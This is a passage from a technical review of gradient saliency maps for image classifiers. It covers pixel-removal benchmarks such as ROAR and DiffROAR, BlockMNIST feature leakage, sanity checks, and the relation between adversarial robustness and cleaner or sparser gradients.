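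The maps had almost no background noise and put little weight on the useless patch. The threshold controls how much remains. In an image of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept the insect and some flowers or grass, while thresholds above the 95th kept mainly the spots on its wings.

RectGrad is a reasonable way to find the largest contributions to the current score, but it can't show that the rest of the gradient was false. It doesn't change the network, so an attacker can still use every route that RectGrad blocks when computing the map.

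### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests like the one Muzellec and colleagues used are hard to interpret because the altered images look nothing like the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels blanked reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Most of the trained network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

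Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), deals with this in three steps. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a saliency method, replaces the top-ranked fraction with the average colour, and trains new networks on the result. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than with random removal. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. These are the average accuracies of five networks on Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes):

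| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12% | 37.24% | 68.37% | 68.13% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 57.51% | 78.36% | 78.82% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 64.64% | 83.14% | 83.30% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 55.32% | 8.34% | 73.05% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 55.03% | 15.69% | 74.24% |

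On intact images, accuracy was 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest therefore barely reduced accuracy. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient was no better than a random guess and that SmoothGrad was often even worse.

But the ranking used signed values, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative derivatives, which can matter as much as the most positive ones. In the gradient and SmoothGrad rows, the two ends of the ranking were about equally useful, and both were far more useful than a random tenth of the pixels. This is some evidence that pixels with large derivatives are informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared the single gradient before ranking, so that only its size counted, the ranking did slightly better than a random one in the removal test.

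The much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are harder to explain, and Hooker and colleagues did not know what caused them. VarGrad keeps only the variation that SmoothGrad averages away. This variation picked out informative regions well, and the removed pixels often covered whole objects, so where the fluctuations occur must depend on the image's content.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so removing scattered pixels leaves enough to fill in the gaps, while removing a solid region does not. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this with a test on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps improved its score. So a speckled map could do badly even if it ranked individual pixels correctly.

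Kim and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10 too. When they removed the top-ranked pixels, the average accuracy was 0.5568 for saliency maps, 0.5562 for random rankings, 0.5536 for SmoothGrad and 0.5385 for RectGrad, where lower is better. RectGrad's advantage was much larger when they kept those pixels instead. However, in an outside comparison, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that RectGrad scored much like the older guided backpropagation on ROAR, and that Grad-CAM did clearly better than both.

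### Bright pixels against dim pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, modified ROAR to compare the two ends of the map directly. They ranked pixels by the size of the derivative, ignoring its sign. For each fraction k, they trained one network on images that kept only the brightest k of the pixels and another on images that kept only the dimmest k. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

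DiffROAR(k) = accuracy(brightest k) − accuracy(dimmest k).

It should be positive if bright pixels are more informative, and it averages zero for a random ranking.

Ordinarily trained networks gave poor results. DiffROAR was positive for a fully connected network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but no better than random for one trained on FashionMNIST. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when k was below about 40%, meaning that the dim pixels were more informative than the bright ones.

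Adversarially trained networks had positive DiffROAR values on all four datasets, and these grew with the perturbation budget used in training. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, DiffROAR for three further architectures was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. Ranking pixels by the gradient of the loss instead of the class score gave broadly similar results.

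These results are hard to reconcile with the Birdsnap and Food-101 figures. One possible reason is that the mask can reveal the class, because it depends on the original network's answer and the retrained network can see which pixels are blank. Signed and absolute rankings produce different masks, so they may reveal the class to different degrees. Retrained networks may also learn different features from the original, which is a serious worry given how much the thirty networks of Woerl and colleagues disagreed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume this doesn't happen.

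Blanking pixels is also a poor way to look for faint patterns, because it creates sharp edges all over the image. These could easily hide a pattern that changes the brightness by only one or two steps. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is better suited to finding them, since it added faint patterns to otherwise intact photographs.

### BlockMNIST

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information about the class was. Each image consists of two 28×28 blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with some lines through it, regardless of the class.

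Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero left almost all of their answers unchanged, so they did not need it. Yet the ordinary networks' saliency maps highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. Because a digit can appear in either place, the network has learned to respond to digit-like patterns in both, and the gradient includes its response to the place without a digit. To test this explanation, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. Among these, the maps of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. These networks had learned to rely on position, since their accuracy dropped to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

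A small calculation shows why leakage makes a network easier to attack. Suppose an image has five relevant inputs, of which one is +1 or −1 according to the class and the other four are 0. The sum

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every image correctly, but its gradient is 1 on all five inputs. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget just above 0.2 can reverse the answer by changing them all. Now replace each xᵢ in the sum with

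max(xᵢ − 0.5, 0) − max(−xᵢ − 0.5, 0),

which ignores any value between −0.5 and 0.5. The gradient is then 1 on the input that holds the signal and 0 on the rest, and no attack with a budget below 0.5 succeeds. The clean map and the robustness have the same cause, which is that the network no longer responds to weak evidence in the wrong place.

Shah and colleagues found the same contrast in networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, trained on data of this kind with five additional inputs that were always 0. Ordinary training gave equal gradients on all five relevant inputs. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.35, large enough to make the plain sum fail, left a gradient only on the input that held the signal. They also prove a version of the result for ordinary training in infinitely wide networks. If gradient descent converges, it reaches a type of classifier that separates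 the classes by the largest possible margin. At least one such classifier has loss gradients of equal size on all relevant blocks and zero gradients on the others.

The network is thus sensitive to the null block, even though the block is neither informative nor needed. Shah and colleagues regard the map's bright pixels there as misleading, because a person will think the lines in the null block influenced the answer. That is a fair criticism of the map as an explanation, but the map accurately shows where an attacker could add a faint digit.

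### Why a clean map proves little

Methods that produce cleaner maps often do so by reproducing the input photograph. Guided backpropagation, for instance, runs the ordinary backward pass but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Its maps are sharp and show recognisable objects.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image in a network with one convolution layer, many filters and random weights. A filter w responds to an image patch y only if w·y > 0, so the filters that respond point somewhat toward y, and their average points along y. The ordinary gradient multiplies each of these filters by a later weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only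 the positive weights, so the filters add up to a picture of the patch. About a thousand 3×3 colour filters are enough for a good reconstruction.

For trained networks, their argument is less formal. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the reconstruction is only partial. When they used the fast gradient sign method to make a trained VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby (a kind of fur hat), the saliency map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

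In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods by destroying what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradient maps changed in both, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

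Integrated Gradients fell in between. As Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, the signs of its values soon became unrelated to the original ones. The bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the dataset. On images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed a modified version of the weight test. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the weights, so a saliency map that consisted entirely of arbitrary responses would pass easily.

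Some newer tests also use data with known answers. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used artificial data generated by logical rules. This extended earlier work in which every saliency method they analysed missed some necessary information in at least one scenario. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds and treats the shape as the correct explanation. It evaluates class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, rather than input gradients. This standard would be incomplete for input gradients, because BlockMNIST shows that a network can be sensitive to places that hold no information in the current image.

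### Which predictions held

The view that rapid fluctuation of the gradient is the main problem fared badly in these tests, at least as an explanation of why bright pixels appear in the wrong places. If it were right, averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad does, should have helped to find the informative pixels. In the retraining tests, SmoothGrad brought little or no improvement, although the signed ranking makes its result on the larger datasets hard to interpret. VarGrad did very well by measuring the fluctuations themselves. On BlockMNIST, SmoothGrad maps still highlighted the null block at all three noise levels that Shah and colleagues tried.

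The pooling view makes few predictions about which regions will be bright. It does imply that fine detail should matter little to the network's answer, which agrees with the filtered-gradient test of Muzellec and colleagues. But the leakage on BlockMNIST also appeared in fully connected networks, which have no pooling or strides, and it disappeared in the same architectures when the digit stayed in one place. Pooling may still explain the grain of a map, which none of these experiments measured.

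Kim and colleagues' patch is what one would expect if training leaves some responses undetermined. The networks trained with the digit always on top are harder to explain this way. Their lower block never carried any information, so little in training would have removed their sensitivity to it, yet their maps were dark there. Leftover sensitivity may have been too weak to see next to the digit. On four other datasets, Shah and colleagues found that gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. Initial weights therefore probably explain little of the noise directly, though random choices during training could still explain much of it.

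If the noise shows real features, bright pixels should be informative. The DiffROAR results contradict this for ordinary ResNets, while the Birdsnap and Food-101 figures support it, and neither procedure is well suited to faint patterns. The BlockMNIST results support a modified version of the view, in which a bright region can reflect a feature that the network has learned but that is absent from that part of the image.

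## Does robustness clean up the map, and do cleaner gradients bring robustness?

In tests by Shah and colleagues, adversarially trained networks had much better saliency maps than ordinary ones, although adversarial training only rewards correct answers on perturbed images and doesn't constrain how the gradient looks. Tsipras and colleagues had drawn attention to this effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), calling it an "unexpected benefit" of robustness, according to Etmann and colleagues. As Noack, Ahern and colleagues recount in *Does Interpretability of Neural Networks Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues suggested that a network that does well on perturbed images must rely on features that the perturbations leave intact. Those perturbations don't fool people either, so the network's features should be closer to the ones people use.

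Researchers have since asked why robust networks have cleaner maps, and whether training a network to have clean gradients makes it robust, but they have not all measured the same property. A map is sparse if most of its total brightness is in a few pixels, aligned if it resembles the image, and faithful if it can be used to predict correctly what the network will do when the image changes. A map can have any of these properties without the others.

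### Alignment as a distance

Etmann and colleagues start with a linear classifier that adds no constant to its score and answers with the sign of S(x) = w·x. The shortest way to change its answer is to move along w until the score reaches zero, a distance of

ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖₂.

Since w is also the gradient, this distance equals the alignment α(x). Both are the image's length times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of length 10, an angle of 60° gives a distance of 5, and an angle of 89° gives 0.17. If such a classifier is easy to fool, its gradient must be nearly perpendicular to the image.

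Adding a constant b to the score breaks the equality, because the distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. In a ReLU network, the constants that each layer adds (its biases) have a similar effect. Without them, doubling every pixel value would double every score, and any function with this property satisfies S(x) = x·∇S(x). With them, the score of class i is

S_i(x) = x·∇S_i(x) + β_i(x),

where the remainder β_i stays the same until some ReLU switches on or off.

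To get from here to robustness, Etmann and colleagues use the linear estimate of the distance to the nearest change of answer, given earlier in the report. Call this estimate ρ̃. Let c be the predicted class and j the rival that gives the smallest distance. The saliency map shows g = ∇S_c, while the attacker follows the difference d = ∇S_c − ∇S_j. They prove that

ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖₂ · ‖d/‖d‖₂ − g/‖g‖₂‖₂ + |β_c − β_j| / ‖d‖₂.

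The middle term grows with the angle between the gradient shown in the map and the gradient used in the attack, and the last term reflects the biases. If both terms are small, a robust network must have an aligned map. The same argument also shows that alignment can exceed ρ̃ by at most these two terms, although Etmann and colleagues do not state this. So in this theory, when the terms are small, a network with an aligned map must also be robust.

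The error terms can be very large. If the two score gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the angle between g and d would be 45°, and the middle term would be 0.77 times the length of the image. Alignment can't exceed the image's length and is usually a small fraction of it. Adding the same function to every class score, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, can also turn g in any direction without changing ρ̃.

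### Alignment on ImageNet and MNIST

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks made robust with a gradient penalty rather than adversarial training. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST. For each network, they ran three kinds of attack on validation images and compared the median distance needed to change the network's answer with the median alignment.

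More robust networks had higher median alignment on both datasets. On ImageNet, alignment grew faster than robustness, while on MNIST it eventually levelled off. The biases help explain this difference. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the share of the score gap that comes from x·d rose from about 40% to nearly 100%, according to Etmann and colleagues' slides for the paper. On MNIST, this share was close to 100% until the median distance reached about 2.4, then fell quickly below 50%, and alignment stopped growing at around the same point.

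The relation was much weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST network, images with better-aligned maps were harder to attack, but an ImageNet network showed no visible correlation. A well-aligned map of one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the photograph would be hard to alter to fool the network.

On ImageNet, even the most robust network's maps seem to have been hardly correlated with the photographs pixel by pixel. The plotted median alignments go up to roughly 400. A 224×224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 388 as a vector, so the pixel values probably went up to 255. If their standard deviation was about 60, a typical image had a length of about 23,000, and an alignment of 400 corresponds to a correlation of less than 2%. A random direction would typically have an alignment of about 60, so the maps were still several times better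 aligned than chance.

Alignment also ignores the sign of the correlation. Etmann and colleagues report that the median of x·g/‖g‖₂ was near zero on ImageNet, so the gradient resembled a photographic negative of the image about as often as the image itself. People who recognise a dog in such a map are probably responding to its outlines, which alignment captures poorly.

### Outlines instead of textures

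In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) studied which features robust networks use. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, with several attack methods and budgets. The adversarially trained networks had sparser saliency maps that mainly followed the contours of objects. Most of the maps they show were made with SmoothGrad, but they report that plain gradients supported the same conclusion.

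Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so a cleaner map might simply come from a network that has learned less. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu also trained an ordinary network and left it underfitted, so that its clean accuracy was similar to that of some robust networks. They then tested all the networks on images altered by style transfer, which replaces a photograph's textures with those of another style but keeps its overall shapes.

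On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network recognised 7.25% of the repainted versions of images it had classified correctly, and the underfitted network recognised 7.16%. The adversarially trained networks recognised between 15% and 21%. On Caltech-256, the figures were 16.83% for the ordinary network, 9.75% for the underfitted one and about 20% to 23% for the adversarially trained ones. The underfitted network did no better than the ordinary one on either dataset, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the shift toward shapes.

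The shift also does not require much measured robustness. The Tiny ImageNet network that Zhang and Zhu trained with the smallest per-pixel budget correctly classified only 0.18% of images under their test attack, but 18.31% of the repainted images. It may have resisted weaker attacks, but its features had changed almost as much as those of networks that did far better under the test attack.

### Why a per-pixel budget favours sparse gradients

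Lunk and colleagues offer a theory of sparsity. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and measure how far an attacker could move the output f in the wrong direction. This is

- max_δ f(x + δ) − f(x) for an image of class 0, and
- f(x) − min_δ f(x + δ) for an image of class 1.

If the loss is the absolute error |f(x) − y| and f stays between 0 and 1, adding the average of these quantities to the ordinary loss gives exactly adversarial training. For an image of class 0, for instance, the ordinary loss is f(x), and adding the attacker's gain makes it max_δ f(x + δ). With cross-entropy, the result is a close variant.

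An attacker who can change each pixel by at most a small ε can change f by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, so the added term works like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Such a penalty favours sparse gradients. For example, suppose a linear score must rise by 1 when one input rises by 1 and another by 0.5, so w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are (1, 0), which use only the input that changes most. The weights with the smallest Euclidean length are (0.8, 0.4), which use both inputs in proportion to their changes.

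The theorem concerns what remains of this penalty as the budget shrinks to zero while the training set and the hidden layer grow. Lunk and colleagues prove that the best networks, or at least a subsequence of them, approach a function that minimises

average ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + a·(complexity of f)

among all functions with the lowest possible average loss. The complexity term measures how large the weights must be to build f out of ReLUs, and a is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. Even a vanishing budget can therefore settle which of several equally accurate classifiers training selects.

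The budget must not shrink too fast. For example, with n training images and n hidden units, setting both the budget and the weight decay to n^(−1/3) satisfies the conditions. The proof also applies only to networks that come very close to the minimum of the training objective, and it does not show that gradient descent finds them.

The theorem requires data everywhere in the region of inputs it covers, which is a more serious limitation for images. It therefore doesn't cover off-manifold directions, which are central to the dispute about saliency noise.

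The theorem's conditions also allow fewer ties for the lowest average loss than its statement suggests. With cross-entropy and data everywhere, at most one function attains the lowest loss, so the gradient penalty has no ties to break. With absolute error, ties occur where both classes are equally likely. Lunk and colleagues illustrate their result with two-dimensional data in which the classes are equally likely inside a central square. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through the square, while training with a per-pixel budget produced a simpler one that ran mostly parallel to the axes. The example shows the mechanism clearly, but applying it to photographs requires an extension of the theorem.

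### How sparse the gradients became

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on real images from CIFAR-10 with different per-pixel budgets, using five random seeds for each budget and the same weight decay throughout. Even small budgets, which hardly affected clean accuracy, reduced the average ‖∇f‖₁ and left more derivatives below each of several fixed thresholds. ResNet50 networks on ImageNet showed the same trend.

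Fixed thresholds are a weak measure of sparsity, because shrinking the whole gradient puts more values below them without changing how the rescaled map looks. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity,

(√n − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of input values. It is 0 when all derivatives have the same size and 1 when only one of them differs from zero, and multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change it. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget on both datasets.

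They trained networks with one hidden layer, the kind their theorem covers, to tell frogs from ships, and report exact values for these networks. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the penalty from the theorem. Adversarial training made the gradients sparser, but only about as sparse as pure noise, since a list of independent Gaussian values as long as a CIFAR-10 image also has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.2.

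The measure also does not depend on where the large derivatives are, so shuffling all the pixels would leave it unchanged. The ImageNet maps look clean partly because their bright pixels form outlines, and sparsity alone does not explain those outlines. Even in those networks, most derivatives were very close to zero rather than exactly zero.

These results are also hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ was about the same after every kind of training they tried on CIFAR-10. Hoyer sparsity depends only on that ratio and the number of inputs, so it must have been about the same too. Their networks were smaller than a ResNet18 and they examined gradients of the loss, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

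### Euclidean budgets

If the attacker has a Euclidean budget, adversarial training penalizes ‖∇f‖₂ instead. This favours short gradients that spread across all the inputs that differ between the classes, as in the example's solution (0.8, 0.4). The theory of Lunk and colleagues therefore predicts that Euclidean adversarial training won't make gradients sparser.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Euclidean training of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 changed their robustness and the size of their gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly at larger budgets. In the two-dimensional example, Euclidean training again gave a simpler boundary than ordinary training, but the boundary ran roughly diagonally through the square.

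Robust networks can shift toward shapes even without a per-pixel budget. Zhang and Zhu's Euclidean-trained networks did about as well on the repainted images as those trained with a per-pixel budget. So if a Euclidean-trained network has a clearer map, it may be because its gradient lies closer to the actual difference between classes. Sparsity is probably not the reason.

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness*. They built artificial brain scans of 32 by 32 pixels in three classes, each with six active patches. One patch was active only in that class, two were each shared with one other class, and three were active in every class. The patches active in every class don't help distinguish the classes, so the ideal map for a class is its pattern minus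 the average of all three classes' patterns.

After McClure and colleagues added noise to the scans, every network they trained still classified all the test scans correctly, but the maps from a network trained with Euclidean adversarial examples correlated best with the ideal map. For the correct class, neither SmoothGrad nor training on randomly perturbed scans made a significant difference. Multiplying the gradient by the input removed nearly all the background noise, but the resulting maps matched the ideal map less well than those from any other method.

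The artificial scans also help to distinguish between explanations of the noise. McClure and colleagues added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, so the most accurate classifier would ignore the background and the patches that all classes share. Any sensitivity in those areas can't reflect a useful pattern that people overlook, and is more likely to come from initialisation or overfitting to the training scans. The better match after adversarial training suggests that this training removed some of that sensitivity.

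They found a similar result with real scans from the Human Connectome Project of 965 people performing seven kinds of task. An ordinary network identified the task with 98.39% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 98.07%, a difference that was not significant. The adversarially trained network's maps again matched best. SmoothGrad improved the ordinary network's maps this time, but less than adversarial training did.

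The ideal maps show where the information is in the data, so comparing a network's map with them tests whether the network uses the right regions, not whether its map is faithful. If an ordinary network responds to an empty background, a faithful map should show that response. McClure and colleagues also question alignment as a measure of interpretability, since methods that mostly reproduce the input would score well.

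### Sparser maps that are less stable

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training can improve one property of a map while worsening another. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels are equally bright and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the brightness. They report that Chalasani and colleagues (2020) had used the same index to measure how much sparser per-pixel adversarial training makes maps.

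Bhusal and colleagues also measured two kinds of stability. For input-side stability, they added random noise to an image and checked how similar its new map was to the old one. For output-side stability, they used relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores. A high ROS is bad because it means the map changes a lot while the scores barely change.

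They then tried to improve stability by smoothing the network's activations during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, they blurred each channel of the activations with a fixed Gaussian filter, combined the blurred channels using learned weights, and added the result to the original activations. The network keeps this step after training, so the saliency map is still the network's own gradient.

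These are the results for plain gradient maps:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FashionMNIST | ROS (lower is more stable) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
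| Imagenette | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset, though only slightly on Imagenette, where the perturbation budget was 1/255. It also improved input-side stability but worsened ROS. Smoothing partly reversed the loss in ROS while preserving the sparsity, but the gain on CIFAR-10 was tiny, and ROS remained worse than the ordinary network's on every dataset.

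ROS may have increased because the networks' scores changed less, rather than because their maps changed more. ROS compares the change in the map with the change in the scores, so it rises if the scores change less and the map changes by the same amount. An adversarially trained network's scores should change less in response to noise in the image. This would explain how the same networks could have better input-side stability and worse ROS.

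Changes in sparsity did not match changes in faithfulness either. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much the network's performance drops (a higher score is better). On FashionMNIST, adversarial training raised sparsity, measured by the Gini index, by 0.20, but the ROAD score fell from 0.22 to 0.21. On Imagenette, smoothing barely changed sparsity but raised the ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19.

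They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps of 20 images from 1 to 5. The average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with added smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand. Some described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharp but incomplete.

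The ratings show that people prefer these maps, but people can prefer a map just because it is clear. The students could not check whether a map was faithful, so they might also have trusted a clear but misleading one.

Smoothing improved the maps of adversarially trained networks but changed their robustness only slightly. Accuracy under attack went from 67.7% to 66.8% on FashionMNIST, from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.2% to 13.5% on Imagenette. So a change to a network can make its gradient more stable and more appealing to people with little effect on its vulnerability to attack.

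### Cleaning only the picture

Cleaner maps do not in general make a network robust. SmoothGrad and the frequency filter of Muzellec and colleagues change the map but leave the classifier as it was, so they do not defend it against attacks. Suppose a gradient consists of a smooth part of length 3 and a perpendicular, speckled part of length 4. After filtering, the map shows only the smooth part, but the classifier's full gradient still has length 5, so an attacker can move the score by 5ε to first order with a perturbation of Euclidean length ε.

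Averaging over noisy copies of an input can improve robustness if the predictions themselves are averaged, as in randomized smoothing. The 2019 paper *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* reports that smoothed classifiers also have perceptually aligned gradients, so the link between robustness and such gradients is not unique to adversarial training. In both cases, the clean gradients are those of the classifier that an attacker has to fool.

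Even a network's own gradient can be clean when the network isn't robust. The gradient may be clean and small at the photograph but large a short distance away, where a multi-step attack will reach it. For the network to be robust, the differences between score gradients have to stay small relative to the gaps between the scores everywhere the attacker can reach.

Sparser gradients can help with robustness, but only under some limits on the attack. Suppose two gradients have the same Euclidean length, but one is spread evenly over all 150,528 input values and the other evenly over 1% of them. To first order, an attack that can change each value by up to a fixed amount moves the score ten times as far with the first gradient as with the second. An attack that limits the Euclidean length of the total change moves the score equally far with both.

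### Training a network to have clean gradients

Alignment offers a more direct route to robustness, at least where the error terms in the bound are small. Etmann and colleagues propose, but do not test, a penalty that would increase it:

λ(‖x‖₂²‖∇S‖₂² − (x·∇S)²).

The penalty equals λ‖x‖₂²‖∇S‖₂² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Training can lower it by turning the gradient toward the image or by shortening the gradient. Etmann and colleagues point out that a shorter gradient would make it hard to attribute any gain in robustness to alignment.

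Noack and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained networks to have particular saliency maps. They first trained a robust network with adversarial examples under a Euclidean budget and computed a SmoothGrad map for each training image, averaging absolute derivatives and setting the weaker values to zero. They then trained a new network with ordinary images and the loss

L(x) + λ‖I(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂,

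where L is cross-entropy, I(x) is the target map and f_c is the new network's output for the correct class. The new network never saw an attacked image.

On MNIST, they compared it with networks trained on two other kinds of target map: the robust network's maps with their pixels randomly shuffled, and SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network. They also compared it with a network trained without target maps but with a penalty on the gradients of all its outputs. All the networks were more than 99% accurate on clean digits.

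| Training | Accuracy under attack | Average gradient length, correct class | Average gradient length, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.05% | 7.43 | 3.93 |
| Adversarial | 90.21% | 2.48 | 1.47 |
| Gradient penalty | 82.86% | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Robust network's maps | 85.17% | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| Robust network's maps, shuffled | 80.83% | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary network's maps | 60.96% | 5.45 | 2.37 |

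Learning from the robust network's maps raised accuracy under attack by about 24 percentage points. Learning from shuffled maps, which had no recognisable structure, raised it by about 20. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from shorter gradients, which is also how Noack and colleagues explain the gain from shuffled maps. A network can't easily learn to reproduce a different random pattern for every image, and keeping its gradient close to zero may be the easiest compromise.

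Noack and colleagues attribute the remaining four points to the quality of the maps, arguing that the two networks had gradients of similar size. The table doesn't support this very well. The gradient for the correct class was twice as long in the network with unshuffled maps, while the gradients for the other classes were shorter. They also chose λ to get the best results with the unshuffled maps, but to match the other networks' training loss with the shuffled maps. Map quality may still have contributed, but this comparison does not isolate its effect.

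Gradient length can't fully explain robustness either. The adversarially trained network was the most robust, although its gradients were longer than those of the network with the gradient penalty. Robustness also depends on the gaps between scores and on the gradients at nearby images, and adversarial training improves the network's answers on those nearby images.

The last row is the simplest check on whether smoothed maps are enough to make a network robust. A network learned from an ordinary network's maps after they had been averaged with SmoothGrad and thresholded to remove weaker values, but it was no more robust than an ordinary one. Its gradients also stayed fairly large, so this result again fits an explanation based mainly on gradient size.

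On CIFAR-10, learning from a robust network's maps raised accuracy under attack from 14.93% to 51.43%. The gradient penalty raised it to 51.34%, and adversarial training raised it to 57.43%. Here the content of the maps gave no measurable advantage over shrinking the gradients, though Noack and colleagues did not repeat the test with shuffled maps. They tested only gradient-based attacks, which can overstate the robustness of networks trained to have small gradients at the original images.

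Using a robust network as the teacher creates a further problem, because its maps may be clear to people but also carry information about a network that has already learned to resist attacks. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained classifiers with an objective that directly promotes perceptually aligned gradients, and found that they were substantially more robust than ordinary classifiers. This is better evidence that the direction of the gradient matters, unless the training also shortened the gradients enough to produce the gain in robustness.
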